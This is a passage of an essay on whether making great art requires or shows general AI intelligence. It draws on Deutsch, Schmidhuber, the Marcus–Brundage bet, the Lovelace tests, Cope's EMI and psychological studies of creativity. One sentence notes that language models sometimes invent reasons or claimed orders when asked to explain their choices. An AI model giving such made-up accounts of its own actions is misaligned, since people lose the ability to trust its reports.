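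The psychologist Steven Pinker raised a good objection in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation hosted by the podcaster Joseph Walker. Deutsch had said that a creative system can't be obedient. Pinker answered that a system could be given just the problem of coming up with a new melody, story or cure, and be free in how it solved that problem without wanting freedom in anything else. Deutsch replied that nobody can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will need. Someone in 1900 who wanted plentiful electricity for the year 2000 would not have thought of uranium, and a machine that couldn't think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power.

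Pinker accepted that the system's knowledge should have no limits, but asked why its goals should be unlimited too. Deutsch said that a creative system has to choose between competing paths, and will reach a dead end unless it can change the values it uses to choose. Deutsch is right about choices within a work. A novelist often discovers that the book should be about someone else. It doesn't follow that the novelist must also be free to abandon writing for politics. Bach wrote cantatas to a church timetable he had not chosen, and some of them are among the greatest music. Deutsch's uranium example is a good argument that great art may need unlimited knowledge, but his case that it needs a disobedient mind is much weaker.

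The two men also disagreed about existing programs. Pinker thought that a poem about electrons on Deutsch's website was "pretty creative". Deutsch did not think ChatGPT was creative, and said that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before. The comparison is unfair because a poem, unlike a new number, has to be apt. In 2012 Deutsch had written that research on general AI had made no progress at all in six decades. That claim would be hard to defend now, since language models were writing research papers by 2026.

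Deutsch has since described what would convince him. In September 2025 Altman asked whether a future model that solved quantum gravity, and explained how and why it had done so, would be an AGI. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* quotes Deutsch's reply, "I think it would, yes." But the solution alone would not be enough for him. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his view that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story, above all how they chose what to care about. On this view, a great novel would be better evidence of general AI if the program could also say why it had chosen to write that novel. But language models will give reasons for anything when asked, and some are invented, like the orders that the narrator of the Mila story claimed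 to have received, so the program's records would be more convincing than its own account.

### Schmidhuber's single drive

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber connects art with intelligence through curiosity. His *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010) describes an agent with two parts. One is a compressor, which keeps learning to store everything the agent has observed in fewer bits. The other chooses the agent's actions and receives a reward whenever the compressor improves. Compressing data means finding patterns in it. Kepler's ellipses, for example, replaced long tables of planetary positions.

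Let $h(\le t+1)$ be everything the agent has observed up to time $t+1$, and let $C(p, h)$ be the number of bits that compressor $p$ needs to store $h$. The reward for curiosity is then

$$r(t+1) = C\big(p(t),\, h(\le t+1)\big) - C\big(p(t+1),\, h(\le t+1)\big)$$

Both terms cover the same observations, but the first uses the old compressor and the second uses the improved one, so the reward measures what the agent has learned rather than how much new data has arrived.

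Suppose a listener hears a tune of 200 notes, each of which can be any of eight pitches. Each note takes 3 bits to store, so without any pattern the tune takes 600. The listener then notices that the second half is the first half played backwards. Storing the first half takes 300 bits, and if the rule for reversing it takes 15, the total falls to 315, for a reward of 285. Later the listener notices that the first half is a 25-note phrase played four times. The phrase takes 75 bits, and if the rule for repeating it takes 10, the total, including the reversal rule, falls to 100, for a further reward of 215. Hearing the tune again brings no reward unless there is another pattern to find. A tune of random notes brings no reward, because it takes 600 bits however long the listener studies it. A single repeated note brings almost none, because the pattern is obvious at once.

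Schmidhuber distinguishes beauty from interest. Of two comparable things, the more beautiful to a given observer is the one that observer can store in fewer bits. A thing is interesting while the observer is still learning to store it in fewer bits. This improvement is the reward that scientists seek by exploring the world, and that artists seek by making things they or their audience can learn to compress further. A child playing with a new toy seeks the same reward.

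This theory mostly supports the sufficiency claim. If every general intelligence needs curiosity to learn without instructions, every one of them will have a motive to make art as well as to do science. They could have that motive without having talent, so the theory doesn't imply that the art would be great. The theory also supports the contribution claim, because a curious program that artists built to look for new patterns in music would be a step towards one that looked for them in nature.

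The theory gives little support to the necessity claim. A small program that only compressed melodies would satisfy the formula and could compose tunes for itself. To compose for people, it would also need to estimate which patterns human listeners already know and which they could learn. So it would still need to understand people, though a rough estimate might be enough for a short tune.

The formula leaves out too much to explain what makes art great. Learning Latin grammar allows a lot of compression, but nobody considers a grammar book great art for that reason. The 200-note tune saves its listener 500 bits and could easily be dull. People also reread *Middlemarch* when they already know what happens. Schmidhuber could reply that they keep finding new patterns, which is probably true of *Middlemarch* but not of a song that someone has loved and known by heart for thirty years.

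### Moruzzi's two hypotheses

Hofstadter, Deutsch and Schmidhuber reason from theories of the mind, while Moruzzi starts from the Nottingham survey of what people find missing in AI. Moruzzi hypothesizes that AI needs many of the same features to become creative as to become general, and that people might still not accept an AI with all of them as creative.

Most of the answers Moruzzi relies on came from an optional question, which 176 of the 203 respondents answered. It asked them to explain how likely they thought AI was to replace human artists within ten years. That question concerns jobs and audiences as well as creativity, and people could answer that fans like a performer with a face. Moruzzi cites one such answer as a sign that having a body matters for creativity, as some researchers think it does for general intelligence. Moruzzi accepts that a survey of non-experts may be the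 wrong kind of evidence for the first hypothesis.

Even if the first hypothesis is true, it doesn't establish the necessity claim, because general AI could share several requirements with creative AI and have many more of its own. The hypothesis does support the evidence claim, because a machine that originated great art would then have at least some of what general AI needs. It also gives Moruzzi a reason to accept the contribution claim, since work on the shared features would help with both kinds of AI.

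The second hypothesis is about what people would accept, so it bears on the sufficiency claim only if being creative depends on people's agreement. Moruzzi suggests that people might refuse because creative machines fall into an "uncanny valley", the roboticist Masahiro Mori's phrase for the unease people feel about robots that look almost human. Moruzzi showed the focus groups a music video in which robot arms play instruments, and one participant would rather have listened without seeing the robots.

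The survey's respondents were less hostile to machines than this suggests. Of them, 52.7% agreed that AI could be creative, and 73.9% thought it could help people to be more creative. If most of them already accepted the possibility in 2019, when nobody had a general AI, it is odd to predict that people would reject it once somebody did. But given the choice, 90.1% would buy a painting by a person over one by an AI, and 93.1% would choose the human album.

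Respondents also judged two paintings and two music clips without knowing that an AI had made one of each. For the paintings, 40.9% found the human one creative or very creative, against 28.6% for the AI's. For the music, the figures were 35% and 20.2%. So these respondents thought the human work was better, which gave them a reason to prefer it apart from any unease about machines. But they compared only one pair of works in each medium, so the result could easily reflect the choice of examples.

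### What people use and what the task requires

One objection to every version of the argument is that a task may not require the abilities people use to do it. People use language, memory and patience to multiply large numbers, but a pocket calculator does it without language or patience. Hofstadter wrongly predicted, in the same book in which he discussed music, that only a generally intelligent program would be able to beat everyone at chess. Perhaps Eliot needed to understand people to write *Middlemarch* only because she was a person, and a machine could write something as good without that understanding.

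The best reply is that an ability is something a system can do, whatever method it uses. A calculator doesn't multiply as people do, but it can multiply. If a program writes an 800-page novel in which twenty characters always act on what they know and want, the program can keep track of what twenty characters know and want, even if it does so by a shortcut. Chess was a poor guide because it has few rules and one goal, so the ability to play it can be completely narrow. A novel may require knowledge of any subject, as Deutsch's uranium example suggests, so a shortcut that worked for many novels on different subjects would have to be about as broad as the understanding it replaced.

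This reply works well for abilities that readers can see in the text, such as wide knowledge, a grasp of character and coherent plotting. It works less well for judging one's own work, because a program could write a thousand versions and leave someone else to choose. It doesn't work at all for learning new kinds of task, which is part of what makes an AI general but which a finished novel can't show. Still, a program that wrote several great novels about very different places and professions, without copying or having a person choose the drafts, would need a breadth that calculators and chess programs lack.

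## Great art as a milestone in definitions and tests of general AI

Most definitions of general AI leave out art, even though writing great novels on many subjects may take broad ability. A few do mention novels or poems, so a program that writes dull poetry could be an AGI under some published definitions but not others. This difference mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test.

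### What company leaders have said

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI" because he dislikes "AGI". He describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including writing, and that could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and write difficult software from scratch. "Extremely good" is a lower standard than great, and a system could be that capable in most fields and still write badly. By late 2026 AI had helped to prove some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, but no machine had written a novel of comparable standing. So the abilities Amodei lists don't necessarily arrive together, and having one is weaker evidence of having the others than his grouping them implies.

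Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has set a higher bar in interviews. He wants to see a system invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, which is much harder than finding new moves in it, as his company's AlphaGo did. In Boden's terms, AlphaGo explored an existing space, and Hassabis is asking for a new one. He also compares AGI with the best people rather than typical ones. He argues that the human brain is the only general intelligence we know of, and that brains of the same basic design produced Einstein's physics and Mozart's music, so an AGI should be capable of work like theirs.

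Hassabis's test would be slow to run. Current models can invent playable games in minutes, but nobody could know that a new game was as good as Go until people had played it for years.

Altman expects great poetry from AI but doesn't seem to treat it as a milestone. The economist Tyler Cowen asked him about it in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (October 2025), an episode of Conversations with Tyler. Cowen thought GPT-5 was "not that good" at poetry, but guessed that within a year OpenAI would have a model that could match the median poem by the Nobel laureate Pablo Neruda. On a scale of 1 to 10, he expected AI to reach 8.8 within a few years but doubted that it would ever reach 10. Altman answered, "I think we will reach the 10, and you won't care." He meant that readers care that a person wrote a great poem, much as chess players care about beating their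 human opponent even though programs can beat them both.

Developers often train a model by grading its answers against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. Cowen thought that this would produce very good poems, but that the best poems might have something no rubric covers, so more training on rubrics could even make them less likely. Altman replied that it might be enough for people to recognise a 10, even if nobody alive could write one. Cowen suspected that humanity only decides which poems are 10s collectively, through a slow and slightly mysterious process. Altman said that any such process could still supply a signal to train on.

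Altman is right that judging is easier than writing, but only living judges can rate a model's work during training. In 1807 Francis Jeffrey, one of Britain's leading critics, called Wordsworth's "Intimations of Immortality" ode the most unintelligible thing in the book it appeared in. A model trained on Jeffrey's ratings would have learned to avoid writing poems like it.

Neither man connected poetry with general AI. In the same interview, Altman named new scientific results and an AI that could run OpenAI better than he does as signs of progress, and he mentioned art as something people would make with the technology. A month earlier, he had suggested quantum gravity as a test of AGI. According to Wisdom of Crowds, a podcast and magazine, Cowen has also said that language models already write poems as good as the median Neruda poem. That would be remarkable, though still well short of Neruda's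 best, and Cowen offered it as an opinion, not as the result of a blind test.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage announced a bet on ten AI tasks, including two kinds of writing. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. If AI systems can perform at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. On money alone, Brundage's side is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above about 91%. Each has also promised that if he wins, he will donate his own stake to charities he chooses.

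They sorted the tasks by how capable a person would have to be to do them.

| Who could do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | 1. Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions. 2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive. 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of *New York Times* quality, without obvious fabrications. 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. |
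| Experts | 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases. 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who is not an expert. |
| The most capable people | 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction. 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays. 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries. 10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. |

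Tasks 7, 8 and 9 allow little or no human involvement. Developers can't use a separate system for each of the ten tasks, but they may tailor a system to a task using about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The two men will together choose a panel of judges to decide the result, and the panel may also decide how general the successful systems are. Both men agree that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that the systems were general.

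Brundage can win even if a system fails both art tasks, writing a Pulitzer-caliber book and an Oscar-caliber screenplay. The system would then have to complete every other task, including Nobel-caliber science. Because he loses if it fails more than two tasks, it must complete at least one of tasks 7, 8 and 9.

Pulitzer caliber is also easier to reach than greatness. The judges award a prize for fiction in most years, and few people now read the 1934 winner, Caroline Miller's *Lamb in His Bosom*. A machine could therefore pass task 7 with a book that nobody would rank among the best novels. The terms don't specify how many such books it must write, and one commenter on the announcement worried that a single fluke would count. Another suggested giving judges unfamiliar books and screenplays, some by machines and some that had won awards, and passing the machine if the judges put its work among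 the winners. That test would settle whether a machine had passed better than arguing about the word "caliber", if the judges saw enough of the machine's books to rule out luck.

Marcus is not neutral, but he has published the only running count of how many of the ten tasks AI has solved. At the end of 2025, he wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved more than four, and perhaps none had solved any. In September 2026, he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of them.

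That count looks strict, and at least part of it is already out of date. Within days, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and the AGI Society noted that the company had used Astra to formalise and verify the proof. This is close to task 10, although that task requires 20 successes out of 20 on proofs from different areas of mathematics. When Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work extensively. On that account, the proof would not meet the bet's rule about human involvement, and neither would any of the prize-winning fiction made with AI so far. Task 7 is probably further off than task 10, since no AI has been shown to have written a book of that quality, even with help.

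In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. AI has since advanced faster than many forecasters expected, so that figure is a poor guide to his chances now.

### Definitions that leave art to one side

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Writers and musicians do paid work too, but they are a small part of the economy, and most of what they are paid for is journalism, advertising and entertainment. A system that did nearly every office job better than people would therefore meet the definition even if it never wrote a good poem, and writing the best poems in the world would not be enough by itself.

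*Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, rates AI systems separately on generality and performance. A system is either narrow or general, and a general one can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The performance rating compares a system with people who have the relevant skill. A *competent* system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an *expert* one reaches the 90th percentile, a *virtuoso* reaches the 99th, and a *superhuman* system outperforms everyone.

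This framework uses art as an example of narrow ability. It rates image generators of the time, such as DALL-E 2, as expert narrow AI because they drew better than most people. It does not require general systems to make art. Even its virtuoso level, the top 1%, would be too low a bar for great art. If 50,000 people can write a publishable novel, 500 of them are in the top 1%, and few of those will ever write a great one.

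*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as a system with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. Its method adapts tests made for people and is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists use to design intelligence tests. It scores AI systems in ten areas, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, and one of the biggest gaps was in storing long-term memories.

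Writing is part of one area, and the standard there is a good essay, not a good novel. Ability beyond a well-educated adult's earns no extra credit in any area, and this cap matters more than the missing art. A program that writes competent essays and one that writes like Chekhov would get the same score if both met the writing standard and were equal at everything else. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure breadth, but it means that a machine could make great art without raising its AGI score.

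Many other proposed tests also leave out art. The AGI Society lists tests from a 2020 survey, and only the 2001 Lovelace Test is about making something original. That test depends on whether the designer can explain the result. The others range from passing as human in conversation to making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Much of the excitement about Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, in which a program explores small games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, said in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026) that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

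### Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 test

The computer scientist Mark Riedl did propose art as a test of general ability, but ordinary art. After the complaint that nothing could pass the original Lovelace Test, Riedl replaced the question of what the designer can explain with a challenge that a person sets. One round of his test works like this:

1. An evaluator chooses a type of work and a set of requirements, which can be anything people can express in ordinary language. In Riedl's example, the evaluator wants a story that has a boy in love with a girl, an alien abduction of the boy, and a talking cat that helps the girl to save the world.
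2. A referee, who is an expert on stories, decides whether an average person could reasonably manage this. Most teenagers could, so the referee allows it. The referee would veto a demand for a 300-page novel without the letter *e*.
3. The program writes its story.
4. The evaluator checks that it is a story and that it meets every requirement. If the cat talks but does nothing to help, the program fails. If the cat helps but the prose is flat and the ending silly, the program passes.

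The evaluator can add as many requirements as it takes to be sure that the program isn't just retrieving an existing story. The test can also compare programs. Each evaluator starts with one requirement and adds another in every round until the program fails. If $H$ is the set of evaluators and $n_i$ is the round in which the program first fails evaluator $i$, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_i n_i$$

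If a program first fails in round 5 with one evaluator, round 8 with another and round 11 with a third, its score is 8, the average of those rounds. Riedl calls this the mean number of challenges passed, but the program passed only 4, 7 and 10, which average 7. The formula's result is always one too high, though this doesn't change how programs rank.

Riedl deliberately left quality out of his test. Evaluators don't judge how beautiful or moving the work is, and it need not be better than an average unskilled person could make. He was testing whether a program could understand a request and carry it out "at the amateur levels". He thought even an amateur story takes common sense, planning and an understanding of what other people think and feel, so a program that could write one to order would have many of the abilities of a human mind. This is a necessity claim about ordinary stories, and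 it is stronger than the claim about great novels because it covers far more work. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) makes an evidence claim instead, that meeting a judge's requirements at least as well as an average person is compelling evidence of intelligence.

In 2014 no story generator could pass Riedl's test, because most needed someone to describe the story's world first. The best current models are at or near the top of his scale. Mollick's ten-page poem in words beginning with *s* meets a demand that a referee would probably veto as too hard for the average person. Because referees can veto such demands, the test can't distinguish a program that writes like a good amateur from one that writes like Eliot.

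### Does great art set the bar too high?

One reader who commented on Marcus and Brundage's announcement objected that hardly anyone can write Pulitzer-caliber books or Oscar-caliber screenplays, so a machine that did so would show much more than AGI. Another said the tasks were beyond "more like 99.99999%" of people, not just 99%. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, published by the consultancy Forrester in September 2026, made a similar complaint, saying that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence and that sceptics keep moving the goalposts. Forrester judged that Astra barely met the first-stage criteria of its own August 2025 definition of AGI, which is based on whether software can teach itself, collaborate and build tools. It also noted that Marcus had co-written a definition with a lower bar. That paper, *A Definition of AGI*, uses a well-educated adult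 as its standard, and such an adult would lose the bet.

The way the bet groups its tasks supports the objection. Marcus and Brundage expect an ordinary adult to manage only four of the ten tasks, yet ordinary adults are the standard example of general intelligence, so failing the other six can't show that a system lacks it. The bet doesn't strictly imply otherwise, since the two men agreed only that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. But when Huang announced that AGI had arrived, Marcus responded by pointing to the same ten tasks, which treats them as requirements for AGI.

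Those who want the higher bar can reply that a general system should match people in every field, and that people include Eliot and Bach. Hassabis's argument from the human brain is a version of this reply. The reply is somewhat stronger because programs are less limited by time than people are. Most people never write a great novel partly because they spend their lives in other work, such as nursing or accounting, and have limited time to practise. A program can be trained on most of what people have written and run in thousands of copies. If it still writes dull fiction, it may be missing something other than practice.

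But thousands of people devote their lives to writing, and very few of them write anything great. They have general intelligence and plenty of practice, so greatness must also depend on something else, such as talent, luck or an unusual life. A system that matched the best person in every field would be more capable than any human has ever been, since nobody has equalled both Eliot and Bach. That is a sensible description of powerful AI, but it describes humanity's best work taken together, not the general intelligence of one person. Here AGI means roughly the breadth of human abilities and the capacity to learn new ones, so the objectors are right that a system can be an AGI without making great art.

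A machine might make great art without being an AGI, so they go too far when they conclude that such a machine would be *beyond* AGI. *Levels of AGI* rates performance and generality separately, and a program can be superhuman at one task and unable to do others, as chess programs are. One commenter suggested that a specialised system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might likewise achieve the Nobel-caliber scientific task without being general. AlphaFold's developers won a Nobel Prize in 2024. A great novel would show very high performance in one field, but only as much generality as writing it requires, which could be much less than an AGI has. This is probably why Marcus and Brundage asked for eight different tasks, ruled out using ten separate systems and let the judges decide how general the winner was.

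## How art could be made without general intelligence

Critics of the claim that great art requires general intelligence think that writing a great novel could take very little generality. Narrow programs have already matched people at chess, and a narrow method that nobody has thought of yet might do the same for novels.

### The chess prediction

Hofstadter held that no program could write beautiful music without emotions like ours. In the same book, he predicted that any programs able to beat everyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people. Asked for a game, one might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

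Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalled this passage after IBM's computer Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996. A program like Deep Blue looks many moves ahead, considering each move it could make, each possible reply, and so on. It scores the resulting positions with a formula and picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent always finds the strongest reply. Davis wrote that Deep Blue knew "astonishingly little about chess". It could not answer whether a bishop on a black square could ever move to a white one, or what checkmate is. It could only produce the next move, though its moves were extraordinarily good.

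Davis still thought that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. Kasparov won the 1996 match because he could step back from the game, see the program's weaknesses and exploit them. Davis expected a faster program to beat Kasparov before long, but he thought that a reasoner who can abstract would still have creative and adaptive powers far beyond one who can't. His defence explains what general intelligence is good for, but it doesn't support Hofstadter's prediction, because Deep Blue, which had no power of abstraction, beat the best player in the world in the 1997 rematch.

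In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell listed what psychologists had found people using when they play chess, including planning, evaluation, redefining the situation and several kinds of learning. Researchers naturally assumed that a program would need these general abilities too, but chess turned out to allow "radical shortcuts", as Chollet (2019) observed in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. A list of the abilities needed to write *Middlemarch*, based on how George Eliot wrote it, could be wrong in the same way.

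A chess program can score a position with a formula, but nobody has a formula for how beautiful a bar of music is. David Cope's composing program avoided this problem.

### How EMI composed

Cope, a composer and professor of music at the University of California, Santa Cruz, began work in 1981 on Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI. Boden gave the program's "Chopin" mazurkas as an example of exploring an existing style. Cope told Radiolab (2010) that when his work was going badly, he asked a programmer whether any intelligent programs could help him. The programmer said there weren't any, but that Cope didn't need one. Cope decided to build "not so much a composing engine, but an analytical engine".

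The lecture slides of Selfridge-Field (2016), in *From Experiments in Music Intelligence (Emmy) to Emily Howell*, and Hofstadter's account of the program together give these steps:

1. Cope encodes a set of pieces by one composer, such as Chopin's mazurkas, as data about their notes.
2. The program finds *signatures*, which are short patterns that recur in that composer's work. It stores them in a dictionary for that composer and type of piece.
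3. It cuts the music into fragments. A simple grammar describes what each part of a piece does. Selfridge-Field (2023) lists its five categories as statement, preparation, extension, antecedent and consequent, which work rather like parts of speech.
4. It joins fragments from different pieces under two constraints. The local constraint is that each voice, meaning each separate line of notes, must flow from one fragment to the next much as it does in the originals. The global constraint is that a fragment must go in a position like the one it came from.

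Suppose the program has just placed a bar in which Chopin's melody was about to step up to a G. It searches other mazurkas for bars that begin on that G and continue the other voices smoothly. If the new piece is nearing the end of a section, it gives priority to bars that came near the end of a section in their original pieces. Hofstadter compares these two constraints to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece has to fit its neighbours and also make sense in the picture.

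Recombining fragments easily produces new pieces. If three fragments would fit at each of 40 joins, the program could build $3^{40}$ pieces, or about 12 billion billion, from a few dozen mazurkas. Quality is harder, and EMI gets most of it from the composer. Chopin wrote every fragment and thought it good enough to keep, so the program doesn't need a way to measure beauty. It also doesn't need to know about grief or Poland, because whatever Chopin's knowledge contributed is already in the notes.

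Cope's *Recombinant Music* traces composing by recombination to the musical dice games of Haydn and Mozart. The composers of those games wrote the bars to be interchangeable, whereas Cope's program EMI has to work out which parts of finished pieces can replace one another.

*Early Cope*, a University of Sussex lecture slide, describes the method's results as often good locally but lacking higher-level structure. The method also works less well for fiction than for music. Davis remarked in his review that music "does not denote", meaning that notes don't refer to things as words do, so a bar from one mazurka can follow a bar from another without contradicting it. If someone cut up Eliot's novels and joined the pieces by the same rules, the story would contradict itself on facts such as who is married to whom.

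### What listeners heard

Hofstadter came across the Chopin imitation in 1995 and played it several times at the piano. He found it slightly nostalgic and new, with a few small glitches, and wrote that he would not have doubted its expressiveness if someone had told him a person composed it. If he had read about how EMI worked without playing its music, he would have paid it little attention.

He then began to test audiences at his lectures. They heard a handful of short two-voice pieces, at least one by Bach and at least one by EMI in Bach's style, and voted on which were which. Usually about two thirds picked out the real Bach, and those who got it wrong were not always the less sophisticated listeners. But one would expect that result if only a third of the audience could tell the difference and the rest guessed, since about half of the guessers would be right.

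He usually played a second pair, a mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI. When he played the pair at the Eastman School of Music, a conservatory in Rochester, almost every teacher of composition or theory took Chopin's piece for the computer's. A student who had also voted wrongly wrote to Hofstadter that she had never seen so many theorists and composers "shocked out of their smug complacency".

If the teachers had been unable to tell the pieces apart, they would have split about evenly. Nearly all of them chose the wrong piece, so they must have heard a difference and thought EMI's mazurka sounded more like Chopin than the real one, or else followed one another. The result is impressive, but it was one vote on one pair of pieces, and any good imitation would seem more authentic beside a less typical Chopin mazurka. Like the more recent blind tests of poems and prose, it measured whether a work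 could pass as a human's rather than whether it was great.

After the listening tests, Hofstadter feared that Chopin, music or the human mind might be much shallower than he had thought. The last possibility troubled him most, because it would mean that a few chips could produce the most powerful art ever made without knowing anything of living, suffering or loving. He had long accepted that people are machines, but he feared that a far simpler machine could make such art.

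None of the three conclusions follows from EMI's success. Chopin may be as deep as Hofstadter believed, because EMI works by reusing what Chopin wrote. If a simple program could compose equally good mazurkas without Chopin's to work from, that would be a reason to think mazurkas are simpler than they seem. Even then, the conclusion about the mind would also require that people and programs make the same thing in the same way. Deep Blue is a counterexample, since it beat Kasparov by search and its win didn't show that his thinking was shallow.

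Hofstadter had always heard music as a message from one soul to another. He saw that if EMI could keep producing pieces that moved him as Chopin's did, he could no longer be confident that such music came from a deep human source. But he suggested a reason to hesitate, which is that style has shallow and deep layers, and a listener may recognise a composer's habitual gestures without noticing that everything else is missing. He was not sure that anyone could clearly separate the two layers.

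### Skill and breadth in people

Some people have artistic skill far beyond their other abilities. *The savant syndrome* (2009) describes people with serious mental disabilities who also have an "island of genius", always accompanied by an enormous memory. One of the best-known cases is Nadia, an autistic child with no language and poor comprehension. From the age of three and a half, without training, she drew animals from memory in convincing perspective and never used an eraser.

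In *Creativity in savant artists with autism*, Pring, Ryder and colleagues tested nine autistic savants whose art an independent examiner had judged good enough for entry to art school. They compared them with nine talented art students, nine autistic adults without artistic talent and nine adults who mostly had learning difficulties. The last two groups matched the savants in age and IQ. In the first task, participants turned squiggles and pairs of parallel lines into pictures. The art students scored best. The savants added more detail to some pictures than the two matched groups did, but their ideas were no more original. In the second task, participants combined simple shapes into recognisable objects, such as a semicircle and a letter J into an umbrella. Here the savants were more original than the matched groups and about as original as the students.

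These groups are too small to settle much, but the results suggest that drawing skill depends less on general ability than coming up with ideas does. Zaidel (2014), in *Creativity, brain, and art*, reached a similar view after reviewing artists with brain damage, dementia and savant autism. Their talent and technique often survived, but Zaidel found little evidence of creativity in the savants' work and argued that new ideas need an intact store of knowledge. *Beauty in the shadow of neurodegenerative disease* describes people with frontotemporal dementia who had never cared about art and began to paint or compose obsessively, producing a lot of emotionally flat work. In the drawing study by Rondini and colleagues, an image generator was likewise much better at carrying out ideas than at coming up with them.

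Savants are weaker evidence for the critics than they first appear, because a savant is not a narrow system. One of the nine had an above-average IQ, and even Nadia could see, move about and recognise things in ways that a drawing program like AARON could not. The term also covers very different people. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences between savant and non-savant* counted 712 of 2,744 autistic children as savants because they had at least one reported exceptional talent, and these children had higher IQs on average than the rest. According to *Explaining and inducing savant skills*, the talents usually fall into five areas: art, music, calendar calculation, mathematics and mechanical or spatial skill. Writing isn't one of them, although psychologists have described a savant poet. So savants give some support to the idea that a narrow system could produce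 fine drawings, but hardly any to the idea that one could write a novel like *Middlemarch*.

### Intelligence tests and creativity scores

Psychologists have also measured how closely intelligence and creativity are related in the general population, usually testing creativity with questions like the one about uses for a brick. They report a correlation, $r$, which is 0 if two scores are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly. Its square is the share of the variation in one score that is associated with variation in the other.

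Kim (2005) pooled many earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.174 between intelligence and divergent thinking, so the two share about 3% of their variation. Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, pooled 849 correlations from 112 studies with 34,610 participants and found 0.25, or about 6%. They attribute the increase to a correction for unreliable tests. The correlation was between 0.31 and 0.37 when researchers gave the task under test conditions, told people to be creative and scored the originality of their ideas.

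Intelligence is less strongly linked to actual creative achievement than to coming up with ideas about bricks, and achievement is closer to art. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021) combined 30 studies, most of which used questionnaires about accomplishments such as publications and awards. The correlation with intelligence was 0.16 overall, 0.19 for science and only 0.09 for the arts, where intelligence accounted for less than 1% of the variation in achievement.

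Everyone in these studies had general intelligence in the sense that matters for AI, so the results don't show that art has little to do with it. Similarly, small differences in eyesight might hardly predict who drives well among licensed drivers, but that wouldn't mean a blind person could drive. Karwowski and colleagues point out that intelligence could be necessary for creative achievement even if the correlation between them were close to zero. Their samples also included no great artists, and the average participant was 27.

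One recent result fits the idea that creativity needs a minimum level of intelligence. In *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026) tested 9,358 students in a Hong Kong enrichment programme. Ten more IQ points went with roughly one more idea per student below an IQ of about 102, but only about 0.3 of an idea above it. They found no such change at 120, the threshold an older hypothesis had proposed. However, they counted ideas without rating them, and intelligence explained very little of the variation in the count, whether above or below 102.

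These studies bear more directly on the sufficiency claim. If more intelligence adds so little to people's artistic achievement, a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still be an ordinary artist.

### Skill and intelligence

Chollet, a Google researcher when he wrote the paper, explains why the same achievement can reveal intelligence in a person but not in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it with a mind that could have learned many other things instead. We can therefore safely infer general ability from a person's good play. The inference fails for a machine that acquired the skill in some other way, as it may have.

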